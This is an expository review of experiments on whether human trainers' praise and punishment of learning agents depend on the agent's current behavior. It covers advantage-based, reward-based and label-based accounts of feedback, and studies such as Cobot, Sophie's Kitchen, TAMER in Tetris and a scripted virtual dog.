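# Does Human Trainers' Feedback Track an Agent's Current Behavior? The Experimental Evidence

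## What it means for feedback to depend on current behavior

A dog trainer may praise a half-right move on the first day of training and scold the dog for the same move a week later, because by then the dog can do better. People who train software agents and robots with praise and punishment may also shift their standards this way. This possibility matters to an agent's designer, who has to decide beforehand what each "good" or "bad" means so that the agent can change its behavior in response.

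Evaluative feedback is praise or punishment, often a number, that a person watching an agent, called the trainer, gives for something the agent has just done. A trainer could judge every action by a fixed standard, so that a half-right move always gets the same response, or could compare each action with the agent's recent behavior.

In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) proposed that people reward improvement and punish decline, which makes a trainer's feedback a "moving target." They imagined someone teaching a dog to jump and touch a colored circle on a wall. At first the trainer rewards the dog just for approaching the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, the trainer gives fewer and weaker rewards for approaching and saves the larger ones for a touch, then for a higher touch. They also gave the example of school, where people don't punish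 a bright fifth-grader for not knowing calculus or keep rewarding a high-school senior for long division. The researchers had not tested this conjecture in an experiment.

### Policies, values and the advantage

An agent moves through a series of situations, called states, and picks one of several actions in each. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which may involve chance. For example, a dog's policy might be to keep to the garden path 90% of the time and cut across the flowerbed the other 10%. The target policy is the behavior the trainer wants the agent to end up with, such as keeping to the path every time.

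Comparing actions requires a measure of how well the agent is doing. Suppose each step earns or loses points according to what the trainer cares about (getting to the house, sparing the flowers), and points further in the future count for somewhat less. These points need not match the praise the trainer gives. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The state value, V(s), is the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from state s onward. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values, weighted by how likely the agent is to pick each action.

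The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the agent would do on average under its current policy:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action can therefore have a high value and no advantage at all, if the agent was going to take it anyway.

In this formula, the current policy sets the weights in V(s) and also affects Q(s,a), because Q(s,a) depends on what the agent does next. A turn toward the house is worth little if the dog always walks into the flowerbed two steps later, and worth more once the dog stops doing that. The worked example below removes the effect on Q(s,a) by holding later behavior fixed.

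Feedback is policy-dependent if a trainer's response to the same action in the same state changes with the agent's current policy. The trainer cannot read the policy directly and, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, has to estimate it by watching what the agent does. Feedback can therefore track only the trainer's impression of the policy, which an experimenter can alter without changing the agent.

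### Three accounts of what feedback means

On the reward account, feedback is a fixed quantity attached to each situation and action, whatever the agent has done before. The simplest agent to build on this account tries to collect as much feedback as possible over time. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that values an action at the feedback it gets now plus the discounted feedback it can collect afterwards, and picks the action with the highest value. If a trainer gives this learner a biscuit for every step toward the house, it may walk back and forth along the path and never go in. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns the agent to its starting point with more reward than punishment.

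*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a learning method that also uses a fixed standard but avoids the loop. A TAMER agent builds a model of the trainer, a function H(s,a) that predicts how much feedback each action will get in each state. It takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future praise. Whenever the trainer gives feedback, the agent compares it with the prediction and corrects the model by a small step. The only inputs to H are the state and the action, so TAMER, like the reward account, assumes that feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy.

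Its designers, Knox and Stone, had doubts about this assumption. They thought trainers were likely to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a way of updating the model that can follow a changing target. This only partly solves the problem. Suppose a trainer rates a middling action at +6 three times early in training and at −4 three times later. A model that weighted all six ratings equally would settle on +1, while one that favored recent ratings would end up near −4. Neither model would record that the trainer's opinion changed because the agent had changed.

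The label account takes feedback as a statement about whether an action matches the target policy. Ho and colleagues formalize this too. Their learner starts with a set of target policies that the trainer might have in mind and revises its belief in each one as feedback comes in:

P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

π\* is a candidate target policy, and fᵢ is the feedback the trainer gave for action aᵢ in state sᵢ. In the simplest version, the trainer rewards an action that matches the target and punishes any other. The agent's current policy does not appear in the expression. This learner treats praise as information about the target policy, while the reward-maximizing learner treats it as reward to maximize, but both models leave out the agent's recent behavior.

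Trainers make mistakes, and a learner built on labels has to allow for them. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, present a method called Advise that treats feedback as "direct labels on the policy". It needs an estimate C of how often the trainer's label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, the probability that the action is a good one is

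C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, three praises raise the probability to about 98 percent. Three scoldings a week later return it to 50 percent, the same as if the trainer had given no feedback. If the trainer was raising the standard, the formula wrongly treats that deliberate change as noise.

Of the three accounts, only the advantage account makes feedback depend on the agent's current policy. It holds that trainers compare an action with what the agent usually does, and give positive feedback if the action is better, negative if it is worse, and zero if it is equally good. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed this account and based a learning algorithm on it, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses the trainer's feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage.

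Researchers do not always classify methods under these accounts in the same way. A survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), lists Advise under direct policy labels, while a longer survey by the same group, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), lists it under feedback as reward. The first survey places TAMER under reward, and the second treats its feedback as something closer to an action value. The later classification makes sense because a TAMER agent considers only the next piece of feedback, so it can do well only if the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account. Its H then resembles the Q values of the policy the trainer wants, which do not change as the agent learns.

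Fixed standards remain common in research that replaces human trainers with simulated ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) bases its simulated ratings on the environment's reward, and an alternative version rates behavior by how far it falls short of what an expert model would achieve. Neither standard changes as the learner improves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of methods that adapt rewards during learning, instead treats human feedback as policy-dependent and closer to an advantage than to a reward.

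### The same action under three policies

A small example shows how the accounts differ. A dog at the garden gate can follow the path to the house (a good action, with a Q value of 10), go the long way round the shed (a middling action, with a Q value of 6), or cut across the flowerbed (a bad action, with a Q value of 0). Its later behavior is the same in every case. The trainer sees it go round the shed.

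If the dog nearly always crosses the flowerbed, V is close to 0 and the detour's advantage is about 6 − 0 = +6. If the dog nearly always takes the detour, V is close to 6 and the detour's advantage is about 0. If the dog nearly always follows the path, V is close to 10 and the detour's advantage is about −4.

| What the dog nearly always does | V | Advantage of the bad action | Advantage of the middling action | Advantage of the good action | Middling action on the reward account | Middling action on the label account |
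|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (flowerbed) | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 | one fixed number | wrong |
| Middling (detour) | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 | the same number | wrong |
| Good (path) | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 | the same number | wrong |

MacGlashan and colleagues give the general version of this argument, with three ranked actions and an agent that already behaves perfectly in every other state. The advantage of the detour falls gradually from positive to negative as a dog learns to follow the path instead of crossing the flowerbed. If p is the probability that the dog follows the path, and detours are too rare to affect the average, the advantage of the detour is roughly 6 − 10p. On the advantage account, the trainer should praise the detour until the dog follows the path about 60 percent of the time, and scold the dog for it after that.

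The reward account requires the detour to get the same number in all three rows, but it does not specify which number. A trainer with a fixed standard might give it +6 for being fairly good or −4 for falling short of the best. A single instance of praise or scolding therefore cannot show whether feedback depends on the policy. A researcher has to compare feedback on the same action after at least two different histories.

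We can distinguish the label account from the reward account only by comparing different actions. In the simplest label account, the detour and the flowerbed are equally wrong, while a fixed reward can be higher for the detour. But labels stay constant only if the trainer's target does, and Knox, Fasel and Stone had the impression that trainers usually accept a range of behavior as good enough rather than having one specific policy in mind. They suggest that this range may shrink when the agent does better than expected, or widen when the trainer gets bored. A trainer whose range is shrinking could label the detour "right" in the first week and "wrong" in the second, which would look just like feedback that follows the advantage.

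### Diminishing returns, differential feedback and successive approximation

The advantage account also predicts that praise for a good action should fade as the action becomes routine. Suppose there are only two actions, worth 10 and 0. When the agent picks the good one half the time, V is 5 and the advantage of the good action is 5. When it picks the good one nine times in ten, V is 9 and the advantage is 1. When it always picks the good one, the advantage is 0, so a perfectly trained agent should get no praise. Punishment for the bad action should grow harsher, because that action's advantage falls from −5 to −9 over the same stretch of learning, and would be −10 for a lapse by an agent that otherwise always picks the good action.

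A stricter consequence is that the advantages in any state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, always average to zero. If the agent takes an action with advantage 1 nine times in ten and an action with advantage −9 the rest of the time, the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. A trainer who consistently praises more than they scold is therefore not literally giving advantages, even if the praise goes up and down with the agent's progress. This hardly matters to a learning algorithm like COACH, which, by MacGlashan and colleagues' derivation, still improves the policy if the trainer adds the same constant to the feedback for every action in a state. But it matters for describing people, because evidence that feedback shifts with the agent's policy is not yet evidence for the stronger claim that feedback equals the advantage.

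When the reward for a good action falls as the agent comes to do it routinely, animal trainers and behavior analysts call the pattern diminishing returns. MacGlashan and colleagues, citing a textbook on behavior analysis (the applied study of how rewards and punishments change behavior), list it among three patterns that trainers learn to use. In differential feedback, the size of the feedback follows the size of the improvement or decline in behavior. In the table above, for example, an agent stuck on the bad action gets +6 for the detour and +10 for the path. In successive approximation, the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the agent can do better, as when the feedback for the detour changes from +6 to −4. Feedback equal to the advantage would show all three patterns without the trainer planning any of them.

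Confusingly, MacGlashan and colleagues call the last pattern "policy shaping", which is also the title of Griffith and colleagues' work on Advise. The two are unrelated. The training pattern depends on the agent's current policy, whereas Advise, as described above, does not use that policy to interpret the trainer's feedback.

Textbook shaping is also gentler than the pattern MacGlashan and colleagues describe. *Shaping*, a chapter in a behavior-modification textbook, defines the procedure as reinforcing successive approximations of a behavior and extinguishing the earlier ones by no longer rewarding them. In the chapter's example, a man called Frank, who never jogs, is first rewarded for walking once around his house. When he does that often, the reward for it stops and he has to do something slightly closer to jogging to earn it, but nobody punishes him for walking. A trainer who used this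 method with the dog would go from praising the detour to ignoring it. An observer who saw only the praise stop could not tell whether the trainer had raised the standard or lost interest, so a change from praise to scolding is much stronger evidence of policy dependence.

A standard can also tighten without anyone judging the learner's policy. Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, had 54 students search a blank screen for a hidden circle by clicking. At the start of a trial, any click within 400 pixels of the circle's center produced a pleasant tone, and a click farther away produced an unpleasant one. The rewarded area shrank with each success until, after ten, it matched the circle's radius of 100 pixels. In the version that shrank at a constant rate, a click 250 pixels from the center would earn the pleasant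 tone at first and the unpleasant one after six successes. The program set the rewarded area by counting successes and following a preset curve. A human trainer might similarly expect more in the third session simply because it is the third. To rule that out, researchers have to compare agents with different histories at the same point in training.

### What a test has to rule out

Fatigue is the most obvious rival explanation. Tapering is a fall over a training session in how often, or how strongly, a trainer gives feedback, and either diminishing returns or fatigue would produce it. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this about earlier reports of tapering. Silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Knox and Stone had TAMER skip every moment without feedback, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention or might have been satisfied and quit. Fatigue should weaken both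 praise and punishment, even if the agent learns nothing, but it doesn't explain why a trainer would start punishing an action that earned praise before. Boredom could even work against policy dependence, if bored trainers accept worse behavior.

Annoyance is harder to exclude, because it can produce that kind of scolding. To show every trainer the same behavior, researchers usually have to script the agent, and a scripted agent does not respond to training. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, which compared feedback on one step of a virtual dog after three different histories, the dog behaved the same way in the last round whatever its trainer had done. Someone who has scolded a detour twice and then sees the dog start it again may scold harder out of irritation. In the middle row of the table, the advantage account predicts feedback near zero, so irritation would push the result away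 from the prediction. After a history of bad behavior, irritation could hide a willingness to praise improvement. Using an agent that learns from the feedback removes much of this problem, but then no two trainers see quite the same behavior.

The instructions can also suggest to trainers how they should respond. Trainers in that experiment heard beforehand that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they saw examples of each. The experiment needs trainers to have a clear impression of the policy, but this description also gives them a baseline, and a person who has just heard that the dog is bad may gather that any improvement deserves a treat. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the experimenters changed what trainers meant by silence just by changing the instructions about it. The test would be cleaner if trainers heard nothing about the agent's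 ability and had to judge it by watching.

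## Trainers give less feedback as an agent learns: Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen and Tetris

Some of the earliest evidence that trainers cut back on feedback came from an online chat room. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where regulars chatted and acted out gestures in a shared "Living Room". Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, staying silent, or starting a "roll call", a local game in which one person announces a sentiment and everyone who agrees joins in. Users could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command, and it also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. It learned each user's tastes separately and combined those of the users in the room.

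Between May 10 and October 10, 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Its average reward went down, though it should have gone up if Cobot was learning to please people. The researchers plotted one running average of praise minus punishment, which reflects how favorable the feedback was, and another of praise plus punishment, which reflects how much feedback there was. Both fell, so the drop in net reward does not necessarily mean that users had come to like Cobot less.

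Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline in feedback. Users' tastes may have changed, since LambdaMOO users prized novelty and often tired of features they had welcomed. Or satisfied users may have given less feedback because they saw no need to keep rewarding the right actions or to punish an occasional mistake. They point to two dedicated trainers in support of the second explanation. User M, who gave feedback 594 times, loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99 percent of the time. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for S chose these 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for an agent choosing at random. Cobot's behavior shifted toward each user's tastes when that user was present, yet both gave feedback less often as the months passed.

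User M is a better example than User S, because Cobot had almost nothing left to learn about M's tastes. It still had plenty of room to improve with S, whose feedback dropped off anyway. The decline across the whole room is even weaker evidence. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, so much of the decline may come from people who tried Cobot when it was new and then lost interest.

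The advantage account does predict a fall like M's. If the agent with two actions worth 10 and 0 picks the good one with probability p, it earns praise of 10(1 − p) for the good action and punishment of 10p for the bad one. The average amount of feedback per action, ignoring sign, is therefore

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

This comes to 5 when the agent picks the good action half the time, 1.8 when it does so 90 percent of the time, and about 0.2 at 99 percent. But under this account, trainers should also punish each mistake more harshly as mistakes become rarer, whereas Isbell and colleagues describe users who let mistakes pass. Their running averages combine praise and punishment for all nine actions, so they can't show whether users punished rare mistakes more harshly or ignored them.

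### Fatigue and other reasons for silence

MacGlashan and colleagues thought fatigue might explain earlier reports of tapering feedback, including the one on Cobot. The Cobot data can't rule this out, because as Cobot got better at pleasing M over the months, M had also spent longer training it. The same problem affects any study that only follows trainers while their agent improves, including a later one in which rewards for a virtual dog fell over many days.

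Feedback can also taper off when the trainer is neither tired nor raising the standard. Suppose a trainer comments only on mistakes, and always with the same strength. If the agent makes 50 mistakes in its first hundred actions and 10 in its last hundred, the trainer's comments drop from 50 to 10. The trainer's response to any given action has stayed the same, as the reward account requires. A trainer who comments only on good actions would go from 50 comments to 90. Some people do consistently comment on only good or only bad behavior from the start.

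The total feedback count therefore depends on both what the agent does and how the trainer responds to each action, so it cannot replace comparing responses to the same action after different histories.

### More feedback as training goes on

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found that feedback increased during training. Its 18 participants played Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. A serious mistake, such as putting the eggs in the oven, sent her back to the start. Participants used the mouse to send messages from −1 to +1, and could click on an object to show that a message was about it. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that treats all such messages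 as reward to maximize. Participants trained her for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task she could then do alone. All but one taught her the whole task.

The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to get used to the job and give less feedback. By the third quarter, many participants were sending about one message per action or more. The average over the whole session was 0.77 messages per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18. In interviews, participants said they had given more feedback once they realized it was helping, even though Sophie did not react right away. Many described her as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. Q-learning does look like this to an observer, because the results of one attempt often show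 only in the next.

So fatigue does not always set in quickly enough to reduce feedback within a training session, and trainers do not automatically give less feedback when they see progress. But the study is weaker evidence against the advantage account than it first appears, because the trend that Thomaz and colleagues report stops after the third quarter, and the account predicts the least praise at the end, when Sophie could reliably bake the cake. The rise could also come from trainers applying a fixed standard, since a trainer who mostly praises will find more to praise as the agent improves.

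On average, 69.8 percent of participants' messages were positive. Thomaz and colleagues at first attributed this to Sophie's progress, but most participants already favored praise in the first quarter, well before she was behaving correctly. They suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or may have stopped punishing her because she seemed to ignore it. The percentage counts messages without considering their size, so it does not by itself contradict the rule that advantages average to zero. For example, seven messages of +0.3 and three of −0.7 would be 70 percent positive and still add up to zero.

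Some of the messages were hints about what to do next rather than judgments of past behavior. Fifteen of the 18 participants praised the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. Many people also used object-specific messages early on and then dropped them, telling the interviewers that these did not seem to be working. They were right, because the learning algorithm ignored which object a message was about.

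### Teachers and critics

Trainers might also deliberately give less feedback because they think the agent has learned enough. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this with undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, who trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris. In each step, the agent chose where to place one falling piece. While the next piece fell, the student could press one key to reward the placement or another to punish it, and repeated presses made the feedback stronger, on a scale from −4 to +4. The researchers counted how often students gave feedback in each block of 80 steps. At the end of each block, they also saved what the agent had learned and measured its skill over 20 games without further training.

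The researchers told 27 students, the teachers, that the agent was learning from their feedback. The other 30, the critics, believed they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. The leading hypothesis was that teachers would sharply reduce their feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which might leave it less skilled than the critics' agents. Some of the researchers had the opposite hunch, that teachers would pay closer attention and give more feedback.

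Over nine blocks, or 720 steps, an analysis of variance found no significant difference between the groups in how often they gave feedback or in how that frequency changed over time (all p > 0.60). The agents' skill did not differ significantly either (all p > 0.33). Because a non-significant result can simply mean that a study was too small, Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 4.67 times as likely under "no difference" as under a standard alternative for feedback frequency, and 4.28 times as likely for skill.

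This counts against the idea that trainers give less feedback over time mainly because they think they have finished teaching, since the critics weren't teaching. But it is little evidence for or against policy dependence, because both groups watched an agent whose play changed as it learned, and a critic can compare a move with the previous ten as easily as a teacher can. Both groups could also get tired. The experiment compared the two roles, so its result would have been the same whether feedback fell steeply in both groups or in neither.

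Knox and colleagues also found that students in every group, in this experiment and the next, gave more total praise per step than total punishment (p < 0.025 in each case). Unlike the percentage from Sophie's Kitchen, this comparison includes the strength of each response, so it does conflict with the rule that advantages average to zero. A lag in the trainer's impression of an improving agent could explain the conflict. The agent's typical action would look better than expected, and feedback measured against the outdated impression would be positive on average. But this would explain a surplus of praise only while the agent was still improving.

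### An agent that plays worse when its trainer goes quiet

For the second experiment, the researchers made the agent's play depend on the trainer's attention. They first changed the instructions, because students in the first experiment had responded so often that there was little room for an increase. Instead of telling students to press a key if the agent "has made a [good/bad] move", the new instructions told them to do so "if you feel it is necessary". This change alone lowered the usual rate of feedback, which shows how much the rate in any of these studies depends on what trainers think the experimenter wants.

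The agent kept a running measure of how often its trainer had been responding, with heavy weight on the last few steps:

a ← 0.2a + (1 if the trainer gave feedback, otherwise 0)

b ← 0.2b + 1

frequency = a / b

If a trainer has responded to every move for a while, the feedback frequency is close to 1. One step without a response lowers it to about 0.2, and a second lowers it to about 0.04. A single response then raises it to about 0.8. The agent ranked its possible moves by expected reward and picked at random among the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. The lower the frequency, the more likely it was to choose the bad moves.

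Students were assigned at random to three groups:

- 19 students trained a "greedy" agent, which always made the move it rated best.
- 30 trained a "reactive" agent, which played worse when they went quiet.
- 30 trained a "yoked" agent, which used the feedback frequency of a matched student in the reactive group. It could therefore play just as badly, but its lapses had nothing to do with its own trainer's silence.

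The third group separates the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play that follows a trainer's silence. If both mattered, trainers should give feedback most often to the reactive agent, less often to the yoked one, and least often to the greedy one.

Among all the students, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The expected order appeared only when Knox and colleagues left out the first two blocks and looked only at successful trainers, whose agents came to clear more than ten lines a game consistently. They reasoned that an agent that hasn't learned to play can't visibly play worse. This left 16 students in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. The reactive group now gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). In a second analysis, the two groups' confidence intervals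 just overlapped, with the greedy group's ending at 0.83 and the reactive group's beginning at 0.82.

This evidence is weaker than Knox and colleagues suggest when they describe it as the first causal link between a learner's misbehavior and a teacher's attention. They selected students by how well their agents learned, which the experiment itself had affected, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining students were comparable. Agents in the greedy group learned to play significantly better than those in the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024). The selection kept 16 of 19 students in the greedy group but only 10 of 30 in each of the others, partly because removing one student also meant removing the matched partner. Students who trained an agent well despite its deliberate bad moves may have been unusually diligent to begin with. Successful trainers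 gave more feedback than average in all three groups, as we would expect if diligence leads to success.

If the effect is real, it answers part of the fatigue objection. A tired trainer has no reason to respond more when the agent starts playing badly, so if feedback recovers, at least some of the earlier lack of feedback came from having nothing to correct. But a sudden bad move could also regain a distracted trainer's attention. Knox and colleagues suggest that the agent may in effect have been punishing its trainer for not paying attention. A trainer with a fixed standard who comments mainly on mistakes would also respond more when the agent made more of them.

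The comparison of frequencies can't distinguish these explanations, because it combines praise with punishment and pools all moves. We would need to know how students responded to the same bad move from an agent that had been playing well and from one that had been playing badly. The advantage account predicts harsher punishment for the agent that had been playing well. Renewed attention predicts more responses of either kind, and a fixed standard predicts no difference.

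### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

Changing only the display, and not the learning method, can also change a trainer's interest. For *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues put a Tetris-playing TAMER agent online and let people train it as often as they liked for seven days. They analyzed data from 51 participants, aged 19 to 63. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw a chart of the agent's "uncertainty", which was high when the board looked unlike any they had already given feedback on.

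Both charts kept people training for longer. The table compares each group's average with the control group's. The last row is the average number of key presses divided by the average number of steps.

| Compared with the control group | Chart of performance | Chart of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | +220% (p < 0.02) | +128% (p = 0.05) |
| Steps (pieces placed) | +565% (p < 0.01) | +274% (p = 0.076) |
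| Presses of a feedback key | +165% (p = 0.034) | +390% (p = 0.016) |
| Presses per step | about −60% | about +31% |

The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Trainers who saw the agent's performance gave more feedback in total but much less per step. The lower rate may reflect a decline in feedback as the agent learned, because these trainers continued for thousands of extra steps, by which time the agent was playing well and they may have had less to say.

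Li (2015), a longer analysis of the same experiment, found that the number of key presses fell over time in all three groups, by far the most slowly in the group that saw the uncertainty chart. Part of this decline came from people leaving, as everyone in the control group had stopped by step 2,800. The software also ended a training session automatically when feedback stopped, so someone who was satisfied with a well-trained agent and watched it without giving feedback would look much like someone who had quit.

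Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that trainers give less feedback mostly because they are tired. People in the control group gave up early, while others doing the same job with a chart on the screen pressed the keys nearly five times as often in total. The control group presumably could have continued but lacked a reason to. This points to motivation rather than fatigue, but motivation is not the same as policy dependence, since a chart can hold a trainer's interest without changing how they judge a move.

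Some of the extra feedback may not have judged the agent's moves, because participants could lower the uncertainty bar by giving any feedback, positive or negative. To test the effect of such feedback, Li took the control group's feedback, added random praise or punishment to some of the steps that had received none, and trained new agents on the result. When a quarter of those steps got random feedback, the new agents' final skill and average uncertainty came close to those of the uncertainty group's agents. The uncertainty group's agents had cleared an average of 645 lines a game after training, compared with 927 in the control group and 1,242 in the group that saw the performance chart, although neither difference from the control group was statistically significant.

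## Rewards for a virtual dog that improves over many days

Ho and colleagues scripted every move of a virtual dog in advance to separate changes in a trainer's judgment from changes in the agent's behavior. All the trainers saw the same steps in the same order and had to respond to each one, so the researchers could check whether trainers rewarded a correct step less once the dog took it routinely. Ho, Littman and colleagues first reported the shorter version, Experiment 2a, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). The 2019 article reanalyzed it and added a longer version, Experiment 2b.

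### The path task and the scripted dog

The dog moves on a three-by-three grid of tiles. It starts at the bottom left, and its house is at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are garden, and the others form a path up the left side and along the top. The trainer has to teach the dog to go home along the path, which takes four steps: up, up, right and right. The first three are intermediate steps, and the fourth takes the dog into the house and ends the "game day".

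After each step, the trainer responded with a slider that ran from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" to "a few delicious treats". "Doing nothing" was in the middle, with scolding halfway to the shock and praise halfway to the treats. Ho and colleagues coded a shock as −1, a scolding as −0.5, praise as +0.5 and treats as +1, and told trainers to treat the two sides as balanced. The slider started in the middle each time, and the next step came only after the trainer responded. Unlike the Tetris trainers, these trainers could not skip a response, so if they lost interest in rewarding a step, it would show up as a smaller number.

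For Experiment 2a, the researchers recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, but lost three people's data to technical problems. The remaining 37 trained the dog for eight game days of up to six steps each. They expected a bonus of up to $0.75, depending on how well the dog later did on its own, but everyone received the full amount.

The dog improved regardless of what the trainers did. A number called ε (epsilon) set how erratic it was. On the first seven days of Experiment 2a, ε was 1.0, 1.0, 0.45, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the dog was perfect on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it took the three correct intermediate steps, then turned down through the garden and back to where it had started. Experiment 2b had 41 participants and lasted 13 days. The dog improved over the first four days (ε = 1.0, 1.0, 0.55, 0.1) and was perfect for the next seven.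 On day 12 it walked the same loop as in 2a, and on day 13 it became erratic again (ε = 0.55).

The two publications define ε differently. In the 2019 article, it is the chance of a wrong step, which would mean that the dog took only wrong steps on the first two days. In the 2015 report, it is the chance that the dog picks at random from all available steps, including the right one. The 2015 definition seems closer to what trainers saw, because the 2019 analysis of 2b includes correct steps from day 2.

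A scripted agent can annoy trainers by ignoring their feedback, but this script imitated a dog that was learning, and people believed it. In 2a, trainers rated the dog's responsiveness to their feedback at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and nobody chose the lowest rating, "not responsive at all". They rated their own skill in training the dog at 5.48 out of 7 on average, and all rated it above 4.

### Smaller rewards for the same correct steps

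In 2a, rewards for the correct intermediate steps fell by 0.034 a day between days 3 and 8 (p < 0.001). On day 8 they were still 0.65, between praise and treats. In 2b they fell by 0.047 a day (p < 0.001), from a fitted starting value of 0.89 to 0.43 on day 12, a drop of about half.

The two experiments agree well. If the starting value of 0.89 is for day 2, the first day analyzed, the fitted line for 2b is at 0.61 on day 8, close to the 0.65 that a different group of people gave on day 8 of 2a. The line falls to 0.42 on day 12, close to the separate estimate of 0.43 for that day.

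This decline concerns only correct steps, so it cannot come from the dog making fewer mistakes, as a drop in total feedback could. It also conflicts with the simplest reward account, under which a step up the path should receive the same reward on day 12 as on day 2. Diminishing returns would produce a change in this direction.

The size has to be checked separately. Suppose a treat, at +1, represents the whole difference in value between a right step and a wrong one. The advantage of a right step is then the probability that the dog would have taken a wrong one. The table compares this prediction with the fitted line for 2b, using the 2019 definition of ε.

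| Day of Experiment 2b | Chance of a wrong step | Reward equal to the advantage | Reward on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0 before the loop | 0 | 0.42 |

A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would have stopped rewarding the dog by day 5. Real trainers were still giving about 0.75 then, and a week later they gave nearly the equivalent of praise for steps the dog had taken correctly every day. If ε means random choice, the prediction for day 2 drops to between a half and two-thirds, but the prediction for the perfect days stays at zero, and rescaling the rewards would not change that.

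The timing of the decline also doesn't fit the advantage account, which predicts that nearly all of the fall should come while the dog is improving and that rewards should then stay flat. A straight-line fit cannot show whether the decline levelled off, but the results for the final days suggest that it continued after the dog was perfect. Rewards were 0.65 after two perfect days in 2a and 0.43 after seven in 2b. The difference of 0.22 is about three times its standard error, although it compares two separate groups of people.

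The dog experiments don't fully support Bahrpeyma's view that an advantage best represents such feedback. They show that people reward a correct step less as training goes on, but provide no evidence that the reward approaches zero at the same rate as the advantage.

### Steps nearer the house

Trainers in 2a also gave larger rewards for steps closer to the house, by about 0.06 a step. The advantage account does not explain this increase when the dog is perfect. The action value Q does rise along the path, because the payoff for getting home counts for more as it gets nearer. The rewards in 2a therefore look partly like a judgment of how good a step is in itself, reduced a little each day. In 2b the increase was smaller, about 0.02 a step, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the decline.

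### Why trainers kept rewarding a perfect dog

Trainers probably did not still expect mistakes when they kept rewarding correct steps. They rated the dog's ability every evening, and Ho and colleagues report that the ratings in 2a followed its real ability very closely, yet people who called the dog excellent still praised it. Expected mistakes could explain the rewards only if trainers changed their impression of the dog very slowly. If the reward is proportional to the chance of a mistake that the trainer expects, a fall from 0.89 to 0.43 means that this expected chance only halved in ten days, seven of which went perfectly.

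Politeness is a simpler explanation. These trainers lost nothing by giving praise and treats, and it may feel unkind to do nothing when a dog has done what you asked. We could model this by adding a constant to the advantage. That would explain why rewards stayed above zero, but they should then have leveled off soon after the dog stopped making mistakes. The comparison between 2a and 2b suggests that they kept falling.

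Trainers may also have worried that the dog would forget. Their bonus depended on its performance without them, so they had reason to keep giving a reward that seemed to be working. Ho and colleagues (2015) suggest that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards, which fits a slow decline better than a sudden stop. They also acknowledge that their model, in which feedback only marks actions as correct or incorrect, does not fully explain why rewards diminished, and they propose adding the trainer's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

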